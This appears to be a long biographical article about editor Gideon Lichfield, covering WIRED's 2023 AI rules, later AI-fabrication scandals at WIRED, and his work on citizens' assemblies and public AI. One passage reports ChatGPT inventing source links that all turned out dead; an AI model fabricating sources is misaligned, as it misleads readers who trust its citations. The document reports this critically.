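| Suggesting story ideas | Yes | It might help with brainstorming, though early tests gave some false leads and boring ideas |
| Marketing emails | Yes, with disclosure | WIRED had already automated them |

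The rules also covered WIRED's editorial newsletters. Roush's *How Wired plans to use, and not use, AI* quotes the warning to contributors that WIRED would treat undisclosed AI text as "tantamount to plagiarism".

Lichfield worried at first that he had been too conservative, but a small experiment reassured him. He asked ChatGPT which American cities a reporter should visit to see how predictive policing, the use of software to forecast crime, affected local people. It gave a plausible list and, when asked to justify the choices, plausible but somewhat repetitive paragraphs about policing in each city. Then he asked when each city had adopted the software, and for sources. ChatGPT supplied links to articles in the local media, all of them dead because it had made them up. Sarah Scire, who interviewed him for Nieman Lab, tried the same questions and got broken links to eight real news outlets.

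The experiment showed that convincing text is no evidence that its sources exist. That still matters, but it is a narrower conclusion than the one he drew. Scire's best guess was that ChatGPT imitated links because it could not search for live articles. She then put the questions to Microsoft's search engine Bing, which used OpenAI's technology and could search the web, and its links worked. So a tool that avoided this particular failure was available within days of the rules' publication.

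### Which reasons still hold

Lichfield told Nieman Lab that AI "simply isn't very good for most of our purposes". He was sure it would improve in some areas but thought many people were overestimating it. His assessment was fair for ChatGPT in early 2023 but not for today's systems, which can search the web, cite real pages and competently cut a 1,200-word story to 900 words. They still make mistakes, but a newsroom can no longer justify a ban by saying that AI writes dull prose or cannot understand a subject or the readers.

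His other reasons do not depend on how good the tools are. Readers take a byline to mean that a person wrote the article, so it is false if a machine did. A writer who secretly hands in a tool's work deceives an editor, even if a better tool copies fewer phrases from other people. Photographers lose a sale whenever a magazine generates a picture instead of buying one, and they will lose more as the pictures improve. Lichfield said WIRED would keep its ban on replacing bought pictures with generated ones at least until AI companies found a way to pay the people whose work their tools relied on. Better software also doesn't settle whether writers should keep finding their own words, because that depends on what makes a good writer.

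Lichfield's distinction between headlines and editing was harder to defend. He allowed AI to suggest headlines because an editor would approve the final choice, but an editor could also approve a machine's cuts. One possible defense is that a bad headline is easier to spot than a small change of meaning in the middle of a long article. *AP creates AI guidelines* (Bauder, 2023) reports that Nicholas Carlson, the editor in chief of Insider, required reporters to write their own stories but let AI suggest edits to make them shorter and clearer.

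Scire had not seen an official AI policy from any news outlet other than WIRED, and David Karpf, a media scholar at George Washington University, told Goudarzi that WIRED's guidelines were the best he had seen. The policy at CityBeat, a Cincinnati weekly, bans AI writing and editing in nearly the same words as WIRED's, so its editors probably worked from WIRED's text. Tess Jeffers, who runs newsroom AI at The Wall Street Journal, said in Columbia Journalism Review's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) that WIRED's work had motivated her team. But the Journal's rules take the opposite tone, opening with the opportunities and not reaching a prohibition until the fifth paragraph, whereas WIRED's opened with what the magazine would not do.

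WIRED's rules were also specific, which made them clear but quick to become outdated. Tav Klitgaard, who runs the Danish news company Zetland, told Columbia Journalism Review that he preferred broad principles for this reason. Lichfield's policy said that WIRED might change its mind as AI evolved, and WIRED did update the rules that May, according to Subscription Insider's *AP Prohibits Use of Generative AI for News Stories or Images* (2023). However, *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026), a study of Norwegian newsrooms, cites research by Dodds and colleagues which found that constant changes leave journalists unsure what they may do.

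### Two failures after he left

In September 2023 researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute compared the AI policies of 52 newsrooms. They found the policies surprisingly alike and often weak on enforcement and oversight, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023). WIRED later had trouble with enforcement and oversight itself.

On May 7, 2025, WIRED published an article by a freelancer calling herself Margaux Blanchard about couples who marry in online spaces such as the game Minecraft. The editor who commissioned it noticed nothing wrong, and Blanchard answered the editor's notes promptly and pleasantly. Then she could not supply the details that WIRED's payment system required, and insisted on PayPal or a check. A suspicious editor ran the article through two AI-detection programs, and both classified it as probably written by a human. WIRED concluded that the article was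 an AI fabrication only after looking more closely at the details and corresponding further with Blanchard. Several people quoted in the article do not appear to exist.

WIRED removed the article that month but did not fully explain what had happened until August 21, after the trade publication Press Gazette had reported the case. *How Wired got duped by an AI freelancer* (Roush, 2025) and *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* (Tobitt) both quote the explanation. WIRED's management admitted that the article had not had a proper fact-check or a second edit by someone more senior, although first-time contributors should generally get both.

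Lichfield's rule did nothing to stop this, because a threat to treat hidden AI text as plagiarism only works on writers with a reputation to lose. Ordinary checking would have worked. An editor at another magazine, who also had doubts about a Blanchard pitch, made up a person as an example of a good source, and Blanchard offered to interview that person. The case also weakens one of the reasons for the rule, Lichfield's 2023 claim that AI could not understand a readership. WIRED's management wrote that you couldn't have made a better WIRED pitch "if you built it in a lab", so AI had apparently produced something that suited WIRED's readers well enough to fool the magazine.

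The second failure began in May 2026, when WIRED published an excerpt from *The Future of Truth*, Steven Rosenbaum's book about how AI affects people's sense of what is real. Shortly afterwards The New York Times found more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations in the book, in a report the Miami Herald republished as *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up by AI*. The journalist Kara Swisher denied saying the words the book attributed to her. Rosenbaum took full responsibility for the errors and pointed out that he had disclosed in the acknowledgments his use of ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing.

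WIRED rechecked its excerpt and found the facts and quotations correct. But detection programs flagged the text as likely AI-generated, and Rosenbaum said he could not remember whether he had pasted in AI passages and lightly edited them. WIRED retracted the excerpt, and on May 29 it published *We Asked the Future of Truth Author to Explain How He Used AI* (Knibbs, 2026), an account of questioning him.

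WIRED was still enforcing the ban on AI text three years later, this time against an excerpt in which it had found no factual errors. That fits Lichfield's view that readers should know what they are getting. The evidence was not ideal, since the detection programs WIRED had tried on the Blanchard article had been wrong. Rosenbaum's own account was stronger evidence, because WIRED's original rules had banned AI editing as well as AI writing. But he had described his methods in the acknowledgments, so an editor could have learned about them before publication by reading that page or asking him.

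The editors Columbia Journalism Review interviewed in 2026 agreed that a written AI policy is not enough. Reuters, for example, trains its staff in AI every year and has a committee that meets monthly to test whether the tools they are using and building meet its standards. Not every newsroom strictly discloses its use of AI. The Handbasket criticized a Fortune journalist who uses AI to help produce articles, usually under his byline alone, and only sometimes tells readers.

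### Leaving WIRED

Lichfield told his staff on May 31, 2023, that he was leaving. In his memo, reproduced in *Wired EIC Lichfield is departing* (Roush, 2023), he said he wanted to spend more time on the question of "how societies can govern themselves peaceably and for the common good" amid fast technological change, geopolitical uncertainty and the climate crisis. He did not yet know what that would mean in practice, but he expected it to include his own reporting and writing, which he had increasingly missed as an editor.

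He offered to stay until mid-September unless a successor was ready sooner. He also planned to help with WIRED's anniversary event in November and to keep making *Have a Nice Future*, the podcast he hosted with his colleague Lauren Goode, at least until then. By coincidence, Zach Seward, the editor in chief of Quartz, announced his departure on the same day (Maher, 2023, *Quartz and Wired editors-in-chief announce departures on same day*).

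Condé Nast named Drummond as his successor on August 10. She came from Vice, where she had run global news and entertainment, and had worked at WIRED earlier in her career. She started on August 28, according to InPublishing's *Condé Nast appoints Katie Drummond*. Two days earlier, Lichfield was due to speak at the Online News Association's annual conference, in a session on how ChatGPT could make journalism better.

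## Writing about democracy and public AI, 2023–2026

Lichfield has worked for himself since leaving WIRED. In 2024 he started Futurepolis, on a subject he had commissioned many stories about as an editor. He also writes for Bloomberg, the Financial Times and Tech Policy Press, a site about technology and democracy. His Tech Policy Press biography says he also consults for pro-democracy groups, media outlets and technology companies, but doesn't name them. Futurepolis argues that technology companies have too much power, so its readers have good reason to ask which ones pay him.

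In 2024–25 Lichfield was a technology policy fellow at Berkeley's Goldman School of Public Policy, where his subject was public AI, meaning AI developed and controlled in the public interest instead of by large companies for their own ends. In 2025–26 he was a policy fellow at Harvard's Ash Center, studying how to bring ideas about democratic reform to a wider public. He also commented on drafts of the Ash Center's *DOCE Beats DOGE* (2026), which thanks him and four other fellows. He does not appear to have announced a new post since the Harvard year ended.

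### An 18th-century design

In a 2026 interview on the podcast That Business of Meaning, *Gideon Lichfield on Fairness & Storytelling*, Lichfield called democracy "the system where the bullies don't get to win" and described today's version as a patchwork on top of something older. He said the people who designed electoral government in the 18th century had no railways or telegraph, so a whole nation could not make decisions together and voters handed them to a few representatives. The designers did not intend this to be democratic. They wanted educated, fairly prosperous men to decide for everyone else. Later generations widened the vote but still gave citizens little part in the decisions themselves.

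He thinks the same design makes government slow. Legislatures take years to draft a law and then seldom revise it. In *How America holds it all together*, a 2025 podcast from the venture capital firm Lux Capital, he gave the example of the European Union's AI Act. Generative AI took off while officials were still drafting the act, and they had to adapt the text. He expected AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to outpace the law again. He also sees a problem with the rules on speech, which date from a time when information was scarce and the danger was that somebody would suppress a useful idea, whereas now falsehoods and junk bury useful ideas. He wants to keep free speech but rethink how citizens become well informed.

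Schneier makes the same diagnosis in *Reimagining Democracy*. He asks what government people would design if they landed on another planet with no institutions to inherit, and calls representation a workaround for slow travel and communication. But the age of the design explains less than either writer suggests. Germany and Spain also have slow lawmaking and disaffected voters, though their constitutions date only from 1949 and 1978. Lichfield could reply that both countries copied the older idea of electing a few people to decide for the rest, but then his objection would be to the idea itself, and its age would matter much less.

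His impatience with American politics follows from this. Lichfield told That Business of Meaning that the many campaigners who assume the Democratic Party will restore democracy once it wins back power underestimate how much the Trump administration has dismantled. He added that the institutions had already been working badly for at least two decades.

He traced his interest to about 15 years earlier, when he had a loose beat on technology and society at The Economist in New York. He went to a meeting of the Open Government Partnership, a group of countries trying to make government more transparent and participatory, and began to ask what people would build if they were inventing democracy now. The partnership began in 2011 and he left The Economist in 2012, so the meeting was near the end of his time there. His concern was older than he made it sound, since he had already blamed a blocked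 political system in his 2008 report on Israel.

### Reforms that need each other

Lichfield wants citizens to have a regular say between elections. He also wants a more capable government, with simpler procedures and better ways of buying technology, and sources that inform people without setting them against each other. In the Lux Capital interview, he compared the field with climate policy. People improving batteries and people drafting a carbon tax both know they are working on climate change, he said, but people reforming government purchasing and people running citizens' assemblies don't usually see themselves as colleagues. He admitted that his own list could look like a grab bag.

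The changes are gradual. He expects the United States to still have a Congress, courts and an executive in 30 or 40 years, and wants them to work much better. He pointed to Estonia as an example of a capable government, which pays some benefits automatically because it already knows who is eligible.

Lichfield's friend Jon Alexander hopes people will come to see themselves as citizens responsible for government rather than consumers of it, and he doubts that better services will restore trust. Lichfield partly disagrees. He thinks people need both services and a say, and that they also need to hear about what government does. He cited the Biden administration, whose staff complained that it had passed large investment programs and nobody knew. Thinking aloud, he suggested that a government might earn more trust by showing citizens how it had handled their own complaints than by advertising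 a national program.

He also said he didn't think any of these reforms could really advance without the others, but his own examples count against that. Estonia automated its benefits without first building a system of citizens' assemblies, and Ireland used assemblies on abortion without first overhauling its bureaucracy. A weaker claim, that people will only trust government again if all three improve, is more plausible, but no country has yet tried to improve all three on a large enough scale to test it.

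### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly selected residents who study a public question together and recommend an answer. Lichfield likes that it brings experts and the public together. He took his explanation of why the two grew apart from the historian Sophia Rosenfeld, who argues that experts gained so much influence over policy in recent decades that many voters came to believe decisions belonged to an unelected elite. In an assembly, ordinary people question the experts for long enough to learn why a problem is hard.

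The format of a meeting matters too. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, New York held conventional public meetings on what to build at the World Trade Center site, with officials on a stage and hundreds of people in the seats. According to Lichfield, the meetings turned into grandstanding because they had no procedure for reaching agreement. The organizer Carolyn Lukensmeyer then ran a structured discussion for 5,000 people at a convention center. The participants rejected all six of the city's proposals, and the city had to start again.

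Ireland is his main example, as it is for most advocates of citizens' assemblies. He told That Business of Meaning that assemblies there had settled same-sex marriage and abortion when politicians could not, and that the assembly now meets every year and is almost a branch of government. He attributed their success to the openness of the process and to stories about members who began on opposite sides and came to understand each other.

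This is broadly right, but some details need correcting. The body that recommended same-sex marriage was a constitutional convention, and a third of its members were politicians. The Citizens' Assembly itself began in 2016 and took up abortion. Voters made the final decision on both issues in referendums. No national assembly met in 2019. In March 2024, voters heavily rejected two constitutional amendments that came from an assembly on gender equality, after the government had changed the wording. The convention's membership supports Lichfield's emphasis on winning politicians over early. The 2024 defeat suggests that agreement within an assembly may not spread to the public.

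He drew a demanding list of conditions from such cases. Everybody must agree that the politicians are failing to solve a serious problem. The politicians must promise to take the recommendations seriously, and the public must know about the process and why it is better than the usual ones. The assembly must then reach a consensus that the politicians adopt. This last condition makes the list partly circular, because he also defines success as adoption. The earlier conditions are more useful, since an organizer can check them before spending any money.

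He used a Tennessee panel on gun violence to show what happens without them. Its 11 members included a firearms instructor who was a combat veteran and a teacher who had lost several students to shootings. They agreed on some gun safety and education measures, but the pro-gun members would not discuss gun control laws. Lichfield told Lux Capital that the organizers had laid little groundwork with legislators. The organizers' press release (Starts With Us, 2024) shows that they invited all 132 members of the state legislature to the unveiling of five proposals, but the proposals were already finished by then, which was late to start seeking support. According to Midbrow's *Don't Shoot*, only one became law, a requirement for gun safety training in public schools.

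Lichfield counted one or two deliberative processes a year in American cities from 2019 to 2024, and about half a dozen for 2026. His recent examples dealt with a stadium site in Fort Collins, Colorado; council pay and the local charter in Lexington, Kentucky; housing in Akron, Ohio; and property taxes in Connecticut. He said it was too early to know whether any of these places would act on the results or repeat the exercise, although Fort Collins voters had already backed their assembly's recommendations in a ballot.

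Politicians have reasons to ignore all this. They have mastered fundraising and turning out voters, and a body that gives citizens a say in daily government reduces their control. A mayor who likes assemblies may also have a successor who doesn't. Reformers can't count on much help from campaigners, who work on voter registration or gerrymandering because these affect who wins the next election. Some reformers want to persuade politicians first, while others want to build a movement large enough to force them to act. Lichfield thinks each approach may suit different places.

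At a meeting Lichfield attended on democratic innovation, a speaker raised a harder objection, that people can game any system. Special interests have learned to exploit campaign finance and would learn to exploit whatever replaced it. Lichfield accepts this. He recalled that an official consultation on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, drew 12 or 14 million comments, mostly from bots. It actually drew about 22 million, and New York's attorney general concluded that nearly 18 million were fake, including some 8.5 million from a campaign funded by broadband companies.

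He answered that assemblies are harder to game than open meetings because organizers choose the members at random from all kinds of backgrounds, so the people with the most time and the strongest views can't simply turn up and take over. He conceded that a determined enough person could probably still subvert one, and that designers would always have to stay a step ahead. This is a good answer to the question of who takes part, but it doesn't address who writes the question and picks the expert witnesses, choices that can steer even a perfectly representative group. The UK government's *Innovation in Democracy Programme workshop evidence pack* also warns that recruiting a representative group can be difficult and expensive, and that an assembly with no real outcome may look like a publicity exercise.

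Partly for these reasons, Lichfield wants assemblies to advise elected parliaments on particular questions and does not share some advocates' hope that assemblies might replace parliaments.

### The case for public AI

Lichfield argued for public AI in "So what, kinda like a bridge, but for AI?", published in Futurepolis on February 7, 2025, just before an international AI summit in Paris. The World Economic Forum republished the piece.

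He began by describing how governments usually deal with infrastructure. A company builds a railway or a power grid, but only where it's profitable. Eventually the government sees that everybody needs the service, and it extends access, sets standards and controls prices. Digital services, however, spread almost everywhere at once, often at no charge, and people depend on them before a government has reacted.

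He argued that the usual remedies were not enough. Regulation works best where failure is easy to recognize, as when a bridge collapses or a water supply becomes contaminated, and AI has too many uses for its failures to be that obvious. Freely available models take some power from the big companies, but anyone can use them to build products that are just as bad. Citizens can advise companies on what good AI would be, but the companies don't have to listen. So he favored a parallel public system, with data centers open to researchers and small businesses, reliable and lawfully obtained training data, models that anyone can adapt, and public standards to guide the work.

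Lichfield compared public AI to several institutions because no single comparison satisfied him. It would support a healthy public debate, as the BBC does, and pool money for research that no company would fund, as the European physics laboratory CERN does. It would also guarantee an affordable service if private firms raised prices or withdrew, as a post office does. He also compared it to a chain of government supermarkets selling healthy food at cost, an idea he conceded sounded crazy.

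His main doubt about public AI was funding. The European Union had reportedly committed $56 million to an open European model, less than a tenth of what the French company Mistral had raised in one funding round. A "CERN for AI" would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years, according to one study. He suggested to Lux Capital that private investors might contribute if public infrastructure freed smaller firms from depending on the AI giants, but he could not say who would make this happen. Some of what he described has since appeared, though on a tiny scale compared with the private industry. The Paris summit launched Current AI, a foundation with $400 million in initial commitments, and in September 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a language model with openly documented training data.

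He gave less attention to who would control the public system. In the post, he cited Twitter as proof that a service can change radically under a new owner. A new government can also change a public service, including the democratic values Lichfield wanted built into its models. He noted that nobody could guess what would become of American public projects under Trump, but treated this as a funding problem. Political control is at least as much of a concern, since a government that controlled a popular AI system could use it for propaganda. The BBC has a charter and a tradition of independence to protect it from ministers, and public AI would need some equivalent.

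Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, at the Harvard lab where Lichfield held his fellowship, also support public AI. In *Policy 101*, they present it as a counterweight to the concentration of advanced models in a few companies.

### What AI does, and who decides

Lichfield generally holds that AI's effects depend on how people choose to use it and on who has the power to choose. In a 2026 interview he illustrated this with *Rewiring Democracy*, a book by Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders that lists ways AI could help or damage courts, bureaucracies and elections. The interview transcript misnames Sanders as Nathan Schneider; his correct name appears in *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026).

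He told the same interviewer that technology "is always just a tool". That is cruder than the line he quoted to MIT Technology Review's readers in 2018, that technology is not neutral. It also fits badly with his case for public AI, which depends on the idea that a model's training data and values affect what it does to society, whoever uses it.

Lichfield expects AI to make lawmaking fall further behind the pace of change. AI could cut needless bureaucracy, but it could equally flood officials with junk or strengthen surveillance. He saw promise in using it to sort large numbers of public comments into themes. Takahiro Anno, a science fiction writer, used AI to gather opinions from the web and group responses to his draft platform when he ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024. He came fifth, with more than 150,000 votes, and won a seat in Japan's upper house the next year. Taiwan has used Polis,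 software that rewards statements many people can agree on, but Lichfield noted that its users are a small and unusually internet-savvy part of the population.

He said an employer can use AI to do the same job with fewer people, or keep the staff and let them do more. A worker can hand over routine tasks and save their attention for the rest. But he thought few people were free to make this choice carefully, because their employer makes it for them or the technology moves too fast. He saw the same danger in education, where students who submit AI-written papers give up the thinking the assignment was meant to make them do.

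Lichfield's 2023 rules for WIRED covered what its writers could do with AI. By 2026 he was more worried about how audiences used it, because people who get their news from ChatGPT have less reason to visit the publications that reported it, and those publications need the traffic. He found some hope in this, because old business models are failing just as AI makes it much easier to build and test a new product.

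Lichfield does not appear to have published a view on catastrophic AI risk. He comes closest in the public AI post, where he says that many people think AI could be dangerous but disagree about how, and about whether the dangers outweigh the benefits. When one of the Lux Capital hosts mentioned the public's fear of an AI takeover as an obstacle to public AI, Lichfield answered the political point but did not address the fear itself. The harms he discusses come from companies and governments misusing AI or failing to control its effects. The view that technology is always a tool leaves little room for the possibility that a system might act against the wishes of the people running it.

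Lichfield expects a long struggle over corporate power. Industrialization brought child labor, pollution and disease before it brought labor laws and social insurance, and he thinks digital technology is at a similarly early stage. He called himself pessimistic in the short term, and in 2025 he thought the United States might go without real democracy for decades. He was relatively optimistic about the longer term because no regime lasts forever.

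### The Protopian Prize

Lichfield's research at Harvard was about helping people imagine a better democracy. In 2026 he returned to speculative fiction with the same aim, through the Protopian Prize. This short story contest is run by Metagov, which studies new forms of governance, and the Public AI Network, the loose coalition that had helped him understand public AI. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of WIRED, coined "protopian" to describe a workable future that is better than the present but not perfect.

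Writers could enter either of two categories, each with a $5,000 award. According to Metagov's *Seminar* (2026), the Public AI Prize was for stories about AI that serves people, including the laws and incentives needed to achieve this, and the Democratic Futures Prize was for stories about collective self-government. Entries had to be 500 to 6,000 words long, and the contest was open from May 1 to July 31, 2026. The Democratic Futures Prize did not accept work written by AI, according to The Grinder's listing, *Democratic Futures Prize* (2026).

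Lichfield's exact role in the contest is unclear. He said he was co-judging it with the novelist Ruthanna Emrys. Metagov calls Lichfield, Emrys and the democracy technologist Liz Barry "stewards". In *Forget Saving the World. Tell Us What 'Better' Looks Like*, Schroeder (2026) names five judges, including Emrys and Hannu Rajaniemi, who had written a story for Lichfield's *Make Shift*. The list omits Lichfield, but it may be incomplete, since it also omits Kelly.

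Emrys gave a good reason for the contest in Reactor's *Five Books About Futures Worth Fighting For* (2026). She cited research by the group Democracy 2076, which found that democracy activists concentrate on what they want to prevent and have trouble picturing a plausible future to work toward. Lichfield hopes that stories will give people a sense of what to demand from their leaders or build themselves, though he called this a first step with far more to do afterward. He said he was not sure his own attempts to tell such stories had had much success yet. No winners appear to have been announced by early December 2026.
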